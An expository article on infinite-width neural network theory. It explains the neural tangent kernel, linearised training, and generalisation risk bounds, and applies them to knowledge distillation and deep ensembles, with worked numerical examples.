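# Infinite-width limits and risk bounds for distilled and ensembled neural networks

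## Distillation, ensembles and risk bounds

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training fits to examples. Its infinite-width limit is the behaviour it approaches as its layers grow wider without bound. Theorists study this limit because an explicit formula replaces the long computation that produces an ordinary network's predictions. They have applied the formula to two common practices, distillation and deep ensembles. Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several networks that differ only in their random starting points. In both cases, theorists want a risk bound, which is a proved upper limit on the error that the student or the average will make on new inputs.

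### Training, risk and bounds

Supervised training begins with n examples, each an input paired with a label, such as a photograph and the word "cat". The network is a function f(x; w) of an input x and a list of parameters w. It computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The width m is the number of units in a layer. A loss function measures the mismatch between outputs and labels. Gradient descent repeatedly computes how the loss would change with each parameter, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

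The simplest case has one parameter, f(x; w) = wx, and one example, x = 2 with label 6. The loss is half the squared error. At w = 1 the output is 2, which is 4 too low, and the slope of the loss is −4 × 2 = −8. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 1.8 and the output to 3.6. The next step takes the output to 4.56. The shortfall shrinks from 4 to 2.4 to 1.44, a factor of 0.6 each time, because the output changes with w at the same rate for every value of w. In a deep network that rate changes as the parameters move, which is the main reason its training is hard to analyse.

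Before training, the software draws the parameters at random, usually from a normal distribution. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) therefore treats a network with randomly drawn parameters as a random function. Training does not remove the randomness, because a large network can fit the same examples in many ways. Two networks trained from different starting points can produce the same outputs on every training example but different outputs on other inputs.

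For a classifier, training error is the fraction of training examples it gets wrong. Risk is the expected error on a new input from the same distribution as the training data. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) define risk for classification as the probability of misclassifying a random instance, and they call the difference between risk and training error the generalisation gap. Computing risk exactly requires knowing the distribution, so experimenters estimate it by the test error, which is the error on examples kept out of training.

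A risk bound has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the sample, the risk is at most B". Suppose a trained classifier gets 2% of n = 10,000 fresh examples wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, bounds its risk by 0.02 + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For δ = 0.05, this is about 3.2%. A bound computed this way falls below the true risk for at most one sample in twenty.

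The same calculation is not valid on the training examples, because training picked the network for doing well on them. The classical remedy is to bound the gap simultaneously for every function that training could have returned. If there are H such functions, this adds ln H to ln(1/δ) under the square root, which makes the bound far too large for modern networks. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) trains an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters. If each parameter is a 32-bit number and there are 50,000 training images, the extra term is about 19. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because a probability of error can never exceed 1 anyway.

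The main experiment of Zhang and colleagues shows that a better way of counting functions would not be enough. They trained that classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then again with all the labels replaced by random ones. Training error was zero both times. Test error was about 14% with the true labels and 90%, the rate of guessing, with the random ones. Any bound that depends only on the training error and the size of the network must give the same number in both cases, and that number has to be at least 0.9. A useful bound must therefore also depend on something else, such as the labels or the particular solution that gradient descent finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that noise adds another difficulty, because if even the best possible classifier errs at a rate q, a network with zero training error has a generalisation gap of at least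 q, however much data it was trained on.

A bound can also be informative but loose. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) bounded the error of networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups at 16–22%, whereas a bound computed from held-out data was around 3%. Their bound applies to networks whose weights are redrawn at random for every prediction, which differ slightly from the networks that training produces. They still thought theorists would be surprised that non-vacuous bounds were possible for networks with so many parameters and so little data.

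### Teachers, students and averages

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They credited an earlier version of the strategy to Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had compressed an ensemble into a single model. The teacher is a trained model or ensemble, and the student is a model, usually smaller, that learns to match the teacher's outputs. When the two have the same architecture, the procedure is called self-distillation.

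An ordinary, or hard, label names a single class, while a soft label gives the teacher's probability for every class. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture whose hard label is "cat" and whose soft label is 0.72 cat, 0.20 fox, 0.06 dog and 0.02 rabbit. The student learns from the soft label that this particular cat looks rather like a fox.

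Often the teacher is so confident that this extra information almost vanishes. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 to which a teacher gives probability 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. The ratio between those numbers is informative, but both are too small to affect the loss. Their solution was a temperature, T. A classifier first computes a score z for each class, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

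p(class k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T is usually 1, and raising it flattens the distribution. At T = 5, ignoring the other seven digits, the probability of a 3 rises to about 6% and that of a 7 to about 1.5%, so the student can learn from both. The student trains at the same temperature and then runs at T = 1.

Where the true labels are available, practitioners usually mix the two kinds. In the notation of Ji and Zhu (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, the loss is

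ρ × (mismatch with the soft labels) + (1 − ρ) × (mismatch with the hard labels)

where the mismatch is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, and ρ is the soft ratio. Pure distillation has ρ = 1 and ordinary training has ρ = 0. Fang and colleagues instead write the hard-label loss plus λ times a divergence from the teacher. This is the same objective up to scale, with λ = ρ/(1 − ρ). Hinton and colleagues also multiply the soft part by T², because its gradients shrink in proportion to 1/T² and the hard labels would otherwise take over as the temperature rises.

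Their paper also shows that when the temperature T is large compared with the logits, and the logits for each example average zero, the gradient of the soft loss is proportional to the student's logit minus the teacher's. Distillation at high temperature is then regression onto the teacher's logits with squared error, the loss that gives the simplest wide-network formulas.

Deep ensembles need less explanation. Train N networks of the same architecture on the same data, start each from its own random parameters, and average what they predict:

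f̄(x) = (1/N) × (f₁(x) + … + f_N(x))

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks as the default ensemble size. They trained every network on the whole training set because random subsamples made the results worse. Random initialisation and a random order of examples made the networks differ enough. For theory, it helps to let the number of networks, N, go to infinity. The average output then becomes the expected output over random initialisations, which a real ensemble estimates from a finite sample.

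Distillation and ensembling are both in current use. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train language models when text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. Averaging several models lowered the loss on held-out text, and a single model distilled from the ensemble kept most of the gain. Self-distillation also helped, which surprised them.

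It is surprising for image classifiers as well. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) considers several networks with the same architecture, the same training set and 100% training accuracy. Their average still tends to have a lower test error than any one of them, although none has training mistakes for the others to correct. A student trained to match that average on the same inputs keeps much of the improvement. On every one of those inputs, a teacher with zero training error ranks the correct class first, as the hard label does, so whatever the student gains must come from the rest of the teacher's probabilities. Since training error is zero throughout, an explanation of these gains has to concern how the networks behave on inputs outside the training set.

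### Kernels and kernel regression

Kernel regression is an older method in which that behaviour is fully explicit. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from its similarities to the training inputs,

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + α_n k(x, x_n)

with the weights α chosen so that the formula returns the correct label on every training example. (Statisticians also use the name for a simpler local average.)

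Suppose inputs are points on a line and similarity halves with each unit of distance. There are two training examples, with label 7 at x = 0 and label 13 at x = 2, so their similarity to each other is 1/4. The weights must satisfy α₁ + α₂/4 = 7 and α₁/4 + α₂ = 13, which gives α₁ = 4 and α₂ = 12. A new input at x = 1 has similarity 1/2 to each example, so the prediction is 2 + 6 = 8. At x = 10, which has little similarity to either example, the prediction falls to about 0.05. With a kernel that loses only a tenth of its value per unit of distance, the prediction at x = 1 would be about 9.9. Both kernels fit the training data perfectly, but the choice between them determines the predictions at other inputs.

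Every valid kernel is an inner product of features, meaning that each input x has a list of numbers φ(x) such that k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). If a model is linear in its parameters, f(x; w) = w·φ(x), then gradient descent on the squared error, started from w = 0 with small enough steps, converges to exactly the kernel regression prediction. The one-parameter model above is an example, with φ(x) = x and k(x, x′) = xx′. The kernel also determines how fast this model learns. At x = 2 the kernel is 4, so the shortfall was multiplied by 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6.

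### From width to a bound

The argument that leads from infinite width to conclusions about students and ensembles has five steps:

1. The network is very wide.
2. A very wide network trains like a linear model with a fixed kernel.
3. The predictions of that linear model have an explicit formula.
4. The formula yields an upper limit on the risk of a student, or of an average of networks.
5. That limit tells us something about the networks that people really use.

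The fixed kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which follows from the network's architecture and the scale of its random initialisation, so nobody has to choose it by hand. Under stated conditions, wide networks provably become nearly linear in their parameters. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) works through the case of shallow networks and connects it to kernel regression. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves that a sufficiently wide network ends up close to the kernel regression predictor. *Learning the gravitational force law and other analytic functions* (2020) summarises a general method for deriving risk bounds, which combines the account of how a wide network learns with older generalisation bounds for kernel methods.

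Ji and Zhu apply the argument to distillation. They assume a wide student, replace it with its linear approximation around the starting parameters, and derive where training ends. They then bound the transfer risk, which is the probability that student and teacher classify a new input differently. This differs from the student's error rate, because a student that always agrees with its teacher makes all of the teacher's mistakes. The student's error rate is at most the teacher's error rate plus the transfer risk, so if the teacher errs on 5% of inputs and the transfer risk is 3%, the student errs on at most 8%.

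Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to averages of students in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*. Their teacher is a policy, a rule for choosing actions that an agent has learned by trial and reward. Their proof relies on a result about infinitely many, infinitely wide networks and on strict assumptions about symmetry in the task. They then run experiments in more general settings where, they state, the assumptions no longer hold.

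No theorem extends these bounds from very wide networks to real networks of modest width, which may behave well or badly for reasons the bounds don't cover. Agreement between theory and experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks. A bound that improves with N implies that larger ensembles should help, and they do tend to, but many other explanations of ensembles imply the same thing. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that averaging and distillation work in real networks because different networks learn different features of the data. A model with a fixed kernel learns no features, so it cannot reproduce this mechanism.

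## What infinite width does to training

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proves that infinitely wide, fully connected networks train with a fixed kernel. In a fully connected network, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The proof starts from an equation that holds at any width.

### From parameters to outputs

Take the squared loss over n training examples, L = ½ Σ_j (f(x_j) − y_j)². Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The parameters w then move continuously down the slope of the loss, at a speed that depends on the learning rate η:

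dw/dt = −η Σ_j (f(x_j) − y_j) ∇f(x_j)

Here ∇f(x_j) is the parameter gradient, the list of rates at which the output at x_j changes with each parameter. By the chain rule, the output at any input x, inside or outside the training set, changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dw/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

df(x)/dt = −η Σ_j Θ(x, x_j) (f(x_j) − y_j), with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when the parameter changes that raise the output at x′ also raise the output at x. If the output at a training input x_j is too low, training raises it, and the output at x also rises in proportion to Θ(x, x_j). The parameters now appear only through Θ. Jacot and colleagues point out that this view is useful because the squared loss is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the outputs but a very irregular function of the parameters.

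The equation does not yet give a solution because Θ depends on the parameters. Θ is random at initialization because the initial parameters are random, and it changes as training updates them. For these reasons, *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the finite-width kernel "an unwieldy object". Infinite width removes both difficulties, through separate mechanisms.

### Why the kernel stops being random

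A network with one hidden layer of m units is enough to show how the randomness disappears:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_i v_i relu(u_i·x)

The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Hidden unit i has incoming weights u_i and an outgoing weight v_i, and all of these start as independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Writing the factor 1/√m into the formula, instead of starting with smaller weights, is the NTK parameterisation. Differentiating with respect to every u_i and v_i gives

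Θ(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ_i [relu(u_i·x) relu(u_i·x′) + v_i² (x·x′) s_i]

where s_i is 1 if unit i is active on both inputs and 0 otherwise. This is an average of m independent random terms, so by the law of large numbers it approaches their expected value. For an input of length 1, the terms of Θ(x, x) have mean 1 and standard deviation √3. The kernel therefore scatters around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.17 at width 100 and 0.017 at width 10,000.

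The output of the untrained network, f₀(x), is also a sum of m independent terms, but it is scaled by 1/√m instead of 1/m, so it stays random in the limit. By the central limit theorem, it approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. The covariance of the outputs at two inputs is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, K(x, x′) = E[f₀(x) f₀(x′)]. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal.

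In deeper networks both kernels follow from a recursion over the layers. Starting from K₁ = Θ₁ = x·x′, and leaving out bias terms, each further layer with activation function σ gives

K_{l+1}(x, x′) = E[σ(a)σ(b)]

Θ_{l+1}(x, x′) = K_{l+1}(x, x′) + Θ_l(x, x′) E[σ′(a)σ′(b)]

where a and b are normal variables with mean zero and the covariances that K_l assigns to x and x′. In the formula for Θ, the term K_{l+1} comes from the weights of the last layer, and the other term from the weights of all the earlier layers. The particular draw of the initial weights appears in neither formula.

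Jacot and colleagues took the layer widths to infinity one at a time. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* instead requires the narrowest layer to be sufficiently wide. For ReLU networks with L hidden layers and inputs of length at most 1, a width of order L⁶ log(L/δ)/ε⁴ brings the initial kernel within (L + 1)ε of its limit, with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Why the kernel stays constant

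The kernel Θ stays nearly constant during training, though the reason is less obvious. In a network with a hidden layer of m = 10,000 units, the output changes with each weight at a rate of about 1/√m, or 0.01. If training moves every weight by about 0.01 in the direction that reduces the error, the output changes by about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which is enough to fit a label. Because each weight moves only slightly, each term in the average that makes up Θ also changes only slightly.

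Liu, Zhu and Belkin make this argument more carefully in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020). A model's tangent kernel is constant exactly when the model is linear in its parameters, so they examine its curvature, the second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. In a network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and fixed outgoing weights, the second derivative for each hidden weight is of order 1/√m, and the mixed second derivatives are zero. With the numbers above, curvature contributes roughly 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01² = 0.01 to the output, compared with 1 from the linear part. At a width of a million, it would contribute 0.001.

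Liu and colleagues dispute the common explanation that the kernel stays constant simply because the weights move little, which is why theorists call the regime "lazy training". They point out that the total distance the weights travel, √(Σ(Δw_i)²), is about 1 at any width, because the output has to change by a fixed amount. They also give examples of networks in which each weight barely moves but the kernel still changes. One example applies a nonlinear function φ to the final output. The gradient of φ(f) is φ′(f)∇f, and since f changes by an amount of order 1 during training, φ′(f) and the kernel change as well, however wide the network is. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network generally has the same effect.

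The change in each hidden unit's activity during training also shrinks to zero as width grows. Jacot and colleagues found this counterintuitive, because people usually think hidden layers learn good representations of the data. In the infinite-width limit they don't, although many tiny changes still add up to a substantial change in the output.

### The linearised network

If curvature is negligible, the network should behave like its first-order expansion around the initial parameters w₀:

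f_lin(x; w) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(w − w₀)

This linearised network is linear in w but usually a complicated function of x. It is the model w·φ(x) from the previous section plus the untrained network's output, with the initial gradient as the features φ(x).

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that the outputs of a network and its linearisation differ by at most a constant times 1/√m throughout training, where m is the width of every hidden layer. The bound holds with probability as close to 1 as desired, given squared loss, a sufficiently small learning rate and a limiting kernel matrix whose smallest eigenvalue λ_min is positive.

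The proof has to avoid circular reasoning, since the kernel stays constant only if the parameters stay near their starting point, and they stay near it only if the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays well above zero. Lee and colleagues begin with a ball around the initial parameters, inside which this eigenvalue is at least λ_min/3. While the parameters are in the ball, the training error falls at least as fast as exp(−ηλ_min t/3). The parameters' speed is at most proportional to the error, so it falls exponentially too, and the total distance they travel is finite. That distance is smaller than the radius of the ball, so the parameters never leave it. A standard inequality for differential equations then shows that the small difference between the kernels leads to only a small difference between the outputs.

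### The prediction at time t

With Θ constant, the equation for the outputs has an exact solution. Write X for the n training inputs, y for their labels, and Θ without arguments for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The errors on the training set obey

d(f(X) − y)/dt = −ηΘ (f(X) − y)

so at time t they equal exp(−ηΘt) times the initial errors. Inserting this into the equation for a new input x and integrating over time gives

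f_t(x) = f₀(x) + A_t(x) (y − f₀(X)), with A_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηΘt))

The prediction is thus the network's initial output at x plus a weighted sum of its initial shortfalls on the training set. Only f₀ is random, and its mean is zero, so the mean prediction over initialisations is

μ_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηΘt)) y

Each factor has its own job:

- Θ(x, X) is a row of n numbers, the similarities between the new input and the training inputs.
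- Θ⁻¹ corrects for similarities among the training inputs, so that ten near-copies of one example do not count ten times.
- I − exp(−ηΘt) is the part of the labels that the network has learned by time t. It is zero at the start and approaches the identity matrix I.
- y holds the labels.

If the labels form an eigenvector of Θ, meaning that the matrix only rescales them by a factor λ (the eigenvalue), then the mean error on them at time t is exp(−ηλt) times its initial value, so the network has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−ηλt) of the labels. The network therefore learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

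If every eigenvalue of Θ is positive, the exponential vanishes as t goes to infinity and the mean becomes Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹y. This is kernel regression with weights α = Θ⁻¹y. Each network ends up fitting the training labels exactly, but its output elsewhere still depends partly on its initial output.

That remnant is what the covariance measures. Since f_t(x) − μ_t(x) = f₀(x) − A_t(x) f₀(X), and K is the covariance of f₀, the covariance of the trained outputs at x and x′ is

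Σ_t(x, x′) = K(x, x′) − A_t(x) K(X, x′) − K(x, X) A_t(x′)ᵀ + A_t(x) K(X, X) A_t(x′)ᵀ

Setting x′ = x gives the initialisation variance. The first term is the variance before training, the last is the variance of the correction that training makes, and the middle two come from the correlation between the initial output and that correction. The formula needs both kernels because K describes the outputs at initialisation and Θ describes how training changes them. The labels do not appear in it, so how much networks disagree about a new input does not depend on the labels they were trained on.

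Lee and colleagues compared these formulas with the outputs of 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, trained on 128 examples. At inputs on the line between two training points, the mean and spread of the outputs followed the predicted curves throughout training. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, interpret the mean μ_t(x) as the output of a deep ensemble of infinitely many infinitely wide networks after training for time t.

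### Two training points

Suppose there are two training inputs with the kernel matrix

Θ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

The one-hidden-layer relu network above has this kernel when both inputs have length 1 and the angle between them is about 57.5°. The pattern (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Suppose the labels are (1, 1) and training stops at ηt = 2. The mean residual, the part of the labels not yet learned, is exp(−1.5 × 2) = exp(−3), or about 5%, so the mean outputs are about (0.95, 0.95). With labels (1, −1), the residual is exp(−0.5 × 2) = exp(−1), or about 37%, and the mean outputs are about (0.63, −0.63). Reducing this residual to 5% takes three times as long, until ηt = 6. Because the inputs are similar, raising the output at one also raises it at the other, which speeds up learning when the labels agree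 and slows it when they differ.

Any other labels are a mixture of these two patterns. Labels (1, 0), for example, are half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). At ηt = 2 the mean outputs are about (0.79, 0.16). The second output started at its correct value of 0 on average, but training on the first example raised it to a peak of 0.19 at ηt = 1.1, before the second example's own error brought it back down.

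A new input of length 1 halfway between the two training inputs has a kernel value of about 0.81 with each of them, so Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹ is about (0.54, 0.54). With labels (1, 1), the mean prediction is 1.03 at ηt = 2 and 1.08 at the end of training. With labels (1, −1), the mean prediction is 0 at all times, by symmetry.

The variance also depends on K, which in this network is 0.5 for each input with itself, 0.317 between the two training inputs, and 0.445 between the new input and either of them. Training reduces the variance at the new input from 0.5 to about 0.015, and the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.12. With labels (1, −1), the trained networks' outputs at the new input are scattered around zero with that standard deviation, so half of the networks classify it as positive and half as negative. On the training inputs, the variance falls to zero.

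Eigenvalues can be far more unequal on real data. Jacot and colleagues computed the largest three for 512 images of handwritten digits and found 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to a nearly constant pattern, which a very wide network learns about 42 times as fast as the next. They cite this difference in speed as a reason to stop training early, since the patterns with small eigenvalues are typically noisier.

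### Other kernels with similar names

The NTK is easy to confuse with the NNGP kernel because both belong to the same infinitely wide network, but the NTK (Θ) compares gradients, while the NNGP kernel (K) compares outputs. For the two inputs above, the ratio of the off-diagonal entry to the diagonal entry is 0.63 for K and 0.5 for Θ, so the kernels differ by more than a constant factor.

K governs training when the hidden weights u_i stay fixed at their random initial values and only the outgoing weights v_i are trained. The hidden units are then random features, fixed random functions of the input, and the model is exactly linear in v at any width. Its tangent kernel is only the first term of the formula for Θ, and that term tends to K as the width grows. In the two-point example, K has eigenvalues 0.817 and 0.183, so at ηt = 2 the part still unfitted is 20% for the labels (1, 1) and 69%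 for the labels (1, −1).

The random-feature model also has a Bayesian interpretation. Lee and colleagues show that infinitely wide networks with only the last layer trained end up distributed exactly like samples from a Bayesian posterior, obtained by conditioning a Gaussian process prior with kernel K on the training labels. When all layers train, the outputs are still normally distributed, but Σ_t is not the posterior variance of any probabilistic model, except in special cases such as a network with no nonlinearity and no biases, where Θ is a multiple of K.

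The empirical kernel is the inner product of gradients in a single finite-width network. It varies with the random initialisation and changes during training, but both effects shrink as the width grows. Lee and colleagues found that a network's empirical kernel at initialisation predicts that network's behaviour more accurately than the infinite-width kernel does. The empirical kernel is less useful for learning what infinite width can achieve. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, image classification was clearly worse with features taken from networks of practical size than with the exact kernel.

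### Conditions

In all these results, the depth and the training set stay fixed while the width grows. A network that is wide enough for 100 examples may be too narrow for 100,000. Adding examples can lower the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, but never raise it, and the width that Lee and colleagues' proof requires grows as 1/λ_min⁴.

That eigenvalue must also be positive. It is zero if the same input appears twice, and no function could fit both copies if their labels differed. Jacot and colleagues proved that it is positive for distinct inputs of unit length when the network has bias terms, at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial activation function. Their proof that the kernel stays constant assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, but they did not think this assumption was essential.

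The learning rate has to be small enough for gradient descent to follow gradient flow. Lee and colleagues require η < 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. In the two-point example, this means η < 1. Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. Twenty steps at η = 0.1 leave 3.9% of the labels (1, 1) and 36% of the labels (1, −1) unfitted, close to the 5% and 37% that gradient flow leaves at ηt = 2.

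Practitioners usually leave out the NTK parameterisation's factor of 1/√m and draw smaller initial weights instead. The network can represent the same functions, but its gradients are larger, so the learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/m. With that scaling, Lee and colleagues prove the same convergence to the linearised network.

The solution is explicit because the loss is squared. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a wide network trained with cross-entropy still follows its linearisation if the targets give every class a positive probability, as a teacher's soft labels do, or if a penalty keeps the parameters near their starting point.

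### Computing the limit

Researchers once had to derive these kernels by hand for each architecture, which could take an experienced person weeks or months. *Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) automated the work in an open-source Python library. The user describes a network once and receives both an ordinary finite network and a function that computes K and Θ for its infinitely wide version. The library translates each layer into an operation on the two kernels, as in the recursion above. Where no exact translation exists, it averages the empirical kernels of many randomly initialised networks. It then evaluates the mean and covariance formulas for any training time, including infinity, without training a network.

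As a test, Novak and colleagues trained 100 networks of width 2,048 on noisy samples of a sine curve. The average prediction and its spread closely matched the infinite-width calculation. They also used the library to compare the infinite-width versions of three architectures on CIFAR-10. The wide residual network, an image model in which some connections skip layers, performed best, followed by the plain convolutional network and then the fully connected network. In all three, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training images.

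## From a fixed kernel to a risk bound for one network

A trained network's risk depends on both its predictions and the true labels of inputs outside the training set, so the formula for its predictions is not enough to determine the risk. Theorists instead bound the risk by measuring how far gradient descent must move the parameters to fit the training labels. If the distance is short, the trained network belongs to a small class of functions, which limits how much it can overfit.

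### The distance to the nearest solution

Take a linearised network whose output starts at zero. Every step of gradient descent adds some combination of the training gradients ∇f₀(x₁), …, ∇f₀(x_n) to the parameters, so the total displacement has the form

Δw = Σ_j α_j ∇f₀(x_j)

At the end of training the output at each x_i equals its label, so the coefficients are the kernel regression weights α = Θ⁻¹y. The squared length of the displacement is then

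|Δw|² = αᵀΘα = yᵀΘ⁻¹y

Δw is the shortest displacement from the starting point that fits the labels. Any other such displacement differs from Δw by a vector perpendicular to all the training gradients, and therefore to Δw itself, so by Pythagoras it is longer.

The quantity yᵀΘ⁻¹y measures how difficult the labels y are for the kernel. It equals the sum of (e_i·y)²/λ_i over the unit eigenvectors e_i of Θ, with eigenvalues λ_i, so it is small when the labels line up with eigenvectors that have large eigenvalues. In the two-point example, it is 2/1.5 = 1.33 for the labels (1, 1) and 2/0.5 = 4 for the labels (1, −1), which are also slower to learn.

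### Rademacher complexity

To turn distance into risk, theorists need a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The Rademacher complexity of a class F on the training inputs is

Rad(F) = (1/n) E[ max over f in F of Σ_i ε_i f(x_i) ]

where each ε_i is +1 or −1 by an independent fair coin toss. It records how well the best function in the class can match random signs. A class with a single function has complexity 0, and a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the training inputs has complexity at least 1.

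Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than the network's output. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every f in F satisfies

risk ≤ training loss + 2 Rad(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the other sample does not change the distribution, so the difference in loss on each pair is as likely to be positive as negative. A function can therefore do much better on one sample than the other only by matching random signs. The factor 2 appears because there are two samples.

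For linearised networks within distance B of the start, the complexity is easy to work out. Given the signs, the best displacement points along Σ_i ε_i ∇f₀(x_i), and the maximum is B times the length of that vector. The signs are independent, so the cross terms average to zero and the expected squared length is Σ_i Θ(x_i, x_i). This gives

Rad(F) ≤ (B/n) √(Σ_i Θ(x_i, x_i))

If Θ(x, x) = 1/2 for every input, the right-hand side is B/√(2n). Doubling it and setting B² = yᵀΘ⁻¹y gives √(2yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n). This expression does not include the number of parameters, which is how the argument avoids the vacuous bounds that come from counting functions.

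### The two-layer bound

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved this bound for actual ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Gradient descent trains only the first layer, while each outgoing weight stays at a random value of +1 or −1. The tangent kernel is therefore only the second term of the formula for Θ in the previous section. For inputs of length 1 it tends to

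H(x, x′) = x·x′ (π − arccos(x·x′)) / (2π)

which is 1/2 when x = x′. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk after enough training is at most

√(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n) + O(√(log(n/(λ_min δ))/n))

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H on the training inputs. For labels of +1 and −1, the same expression bounds the probability of misclassifying a new input.

The theorem requires λ_min to be positive, which holds if no two training inputs are parallel. It also requires initial weights small enough that the untrained output hardly matters, and a width that exceeds a polynomial in n, 1/λ_min and 1/δ. Just to guarantee zero training error, the proof uses a width of order n⁶/λ_min⁴, with further factors for δ and the scale of the initial weights.

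Width keeps the class of reachable networks close to linear. A ReLU unit is linear in its weights as long as it stays active or stays inactive on each training input. In a very wide network, each unit's weights move so little that only a small fraction of units switch. Arora and colleagues show that the total distance the weights move is then close to √(yᵀH⁻¹y), and that the Rademacher complexity is close to B/√(2n), the value for a linear class.

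With n = 10,000 examples and yᵀH⁻¹y = 50, the main term is √(100/10,000) = 0.1, so the network misclassifies at most about 10% of new inputs, plus the smaller second term. If every label is instead a coin toss, the average of yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of 1/λ_i over the eigenvalues of H. These eigenvalues add up to n/2, so the sum of their inverses is at least 2n, or 20,000. A value of 20,000 makes the main term 2, so the bound is vacuous. The bound thus distinguishes random labels from true ones, as Zhang and colleagues' experiment requires.

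The same calculation shows that the bound handles label noise poorly. Suppose noise flips 5% of otherwise easy labels. The flips have variance 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19, which adds at least 0.19 × 2n = 0.38n to the average of the bound's label-dependent term and raises the bound to about √0.76 = 0.87. To fit noisy labels exactly, the network's weights must move far from their initial values, and the bound grows with the whole distance even if the extra movement does little harm.

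For noiseless labels that follow a simple rule, yᵀH⁻¹y stays below a fixed limit however many examples there are. Arora and colleagues prove that if y = (b·x)^p, where p is 1 or an even number and b is a unit vector, then √(yᵀH⁻¹y) ≤ 3p. So yᵀH⁻¹y is at most 9 for a linear rule and 36 for a quadratic one. At n = 10,000, these limits make the main term of the risk bound 0.04 and 0.08, respectively. For a sum of such rules, √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most the sum of the values for each rule, so sums are learnable too.

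They also tested the measure √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n) on pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR, with 10,000 training images and 10,000 hidden units. As they replaced more of the labels with random ones, the measure and the test error rate rose together. True labels lined up with the top eigenvectors of H, whereas random labels spread almost evenly over all of them, which also explains why networks take longer to fit random labels. The networks were far narrower than the theorem requires, so the experiments support using the measure to gauge difficulty but do not test the theorem's guarantee.

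### Deep networks

Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to ReLU networks with L layers, where every layer is trained. Their algorithm is one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which makes one parameter update for each of the n training examples. It saves the network before every update and returns one of the n saved networks at random.

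This procedure allows a proof without Rademacher complexity. Each network is saved before it is trained on the next example, so its error on that example is an unbiased estimate of its risk. The average of these errors is close to the average risk of the saved networks. The proof must then show that the errors are small. Near the starting point, the network is almost linear in its parameters, so the loss is almost convex. Standard results on convex optimisation then limit how much worse gradient descent can do than the best fixed parameters nearby.

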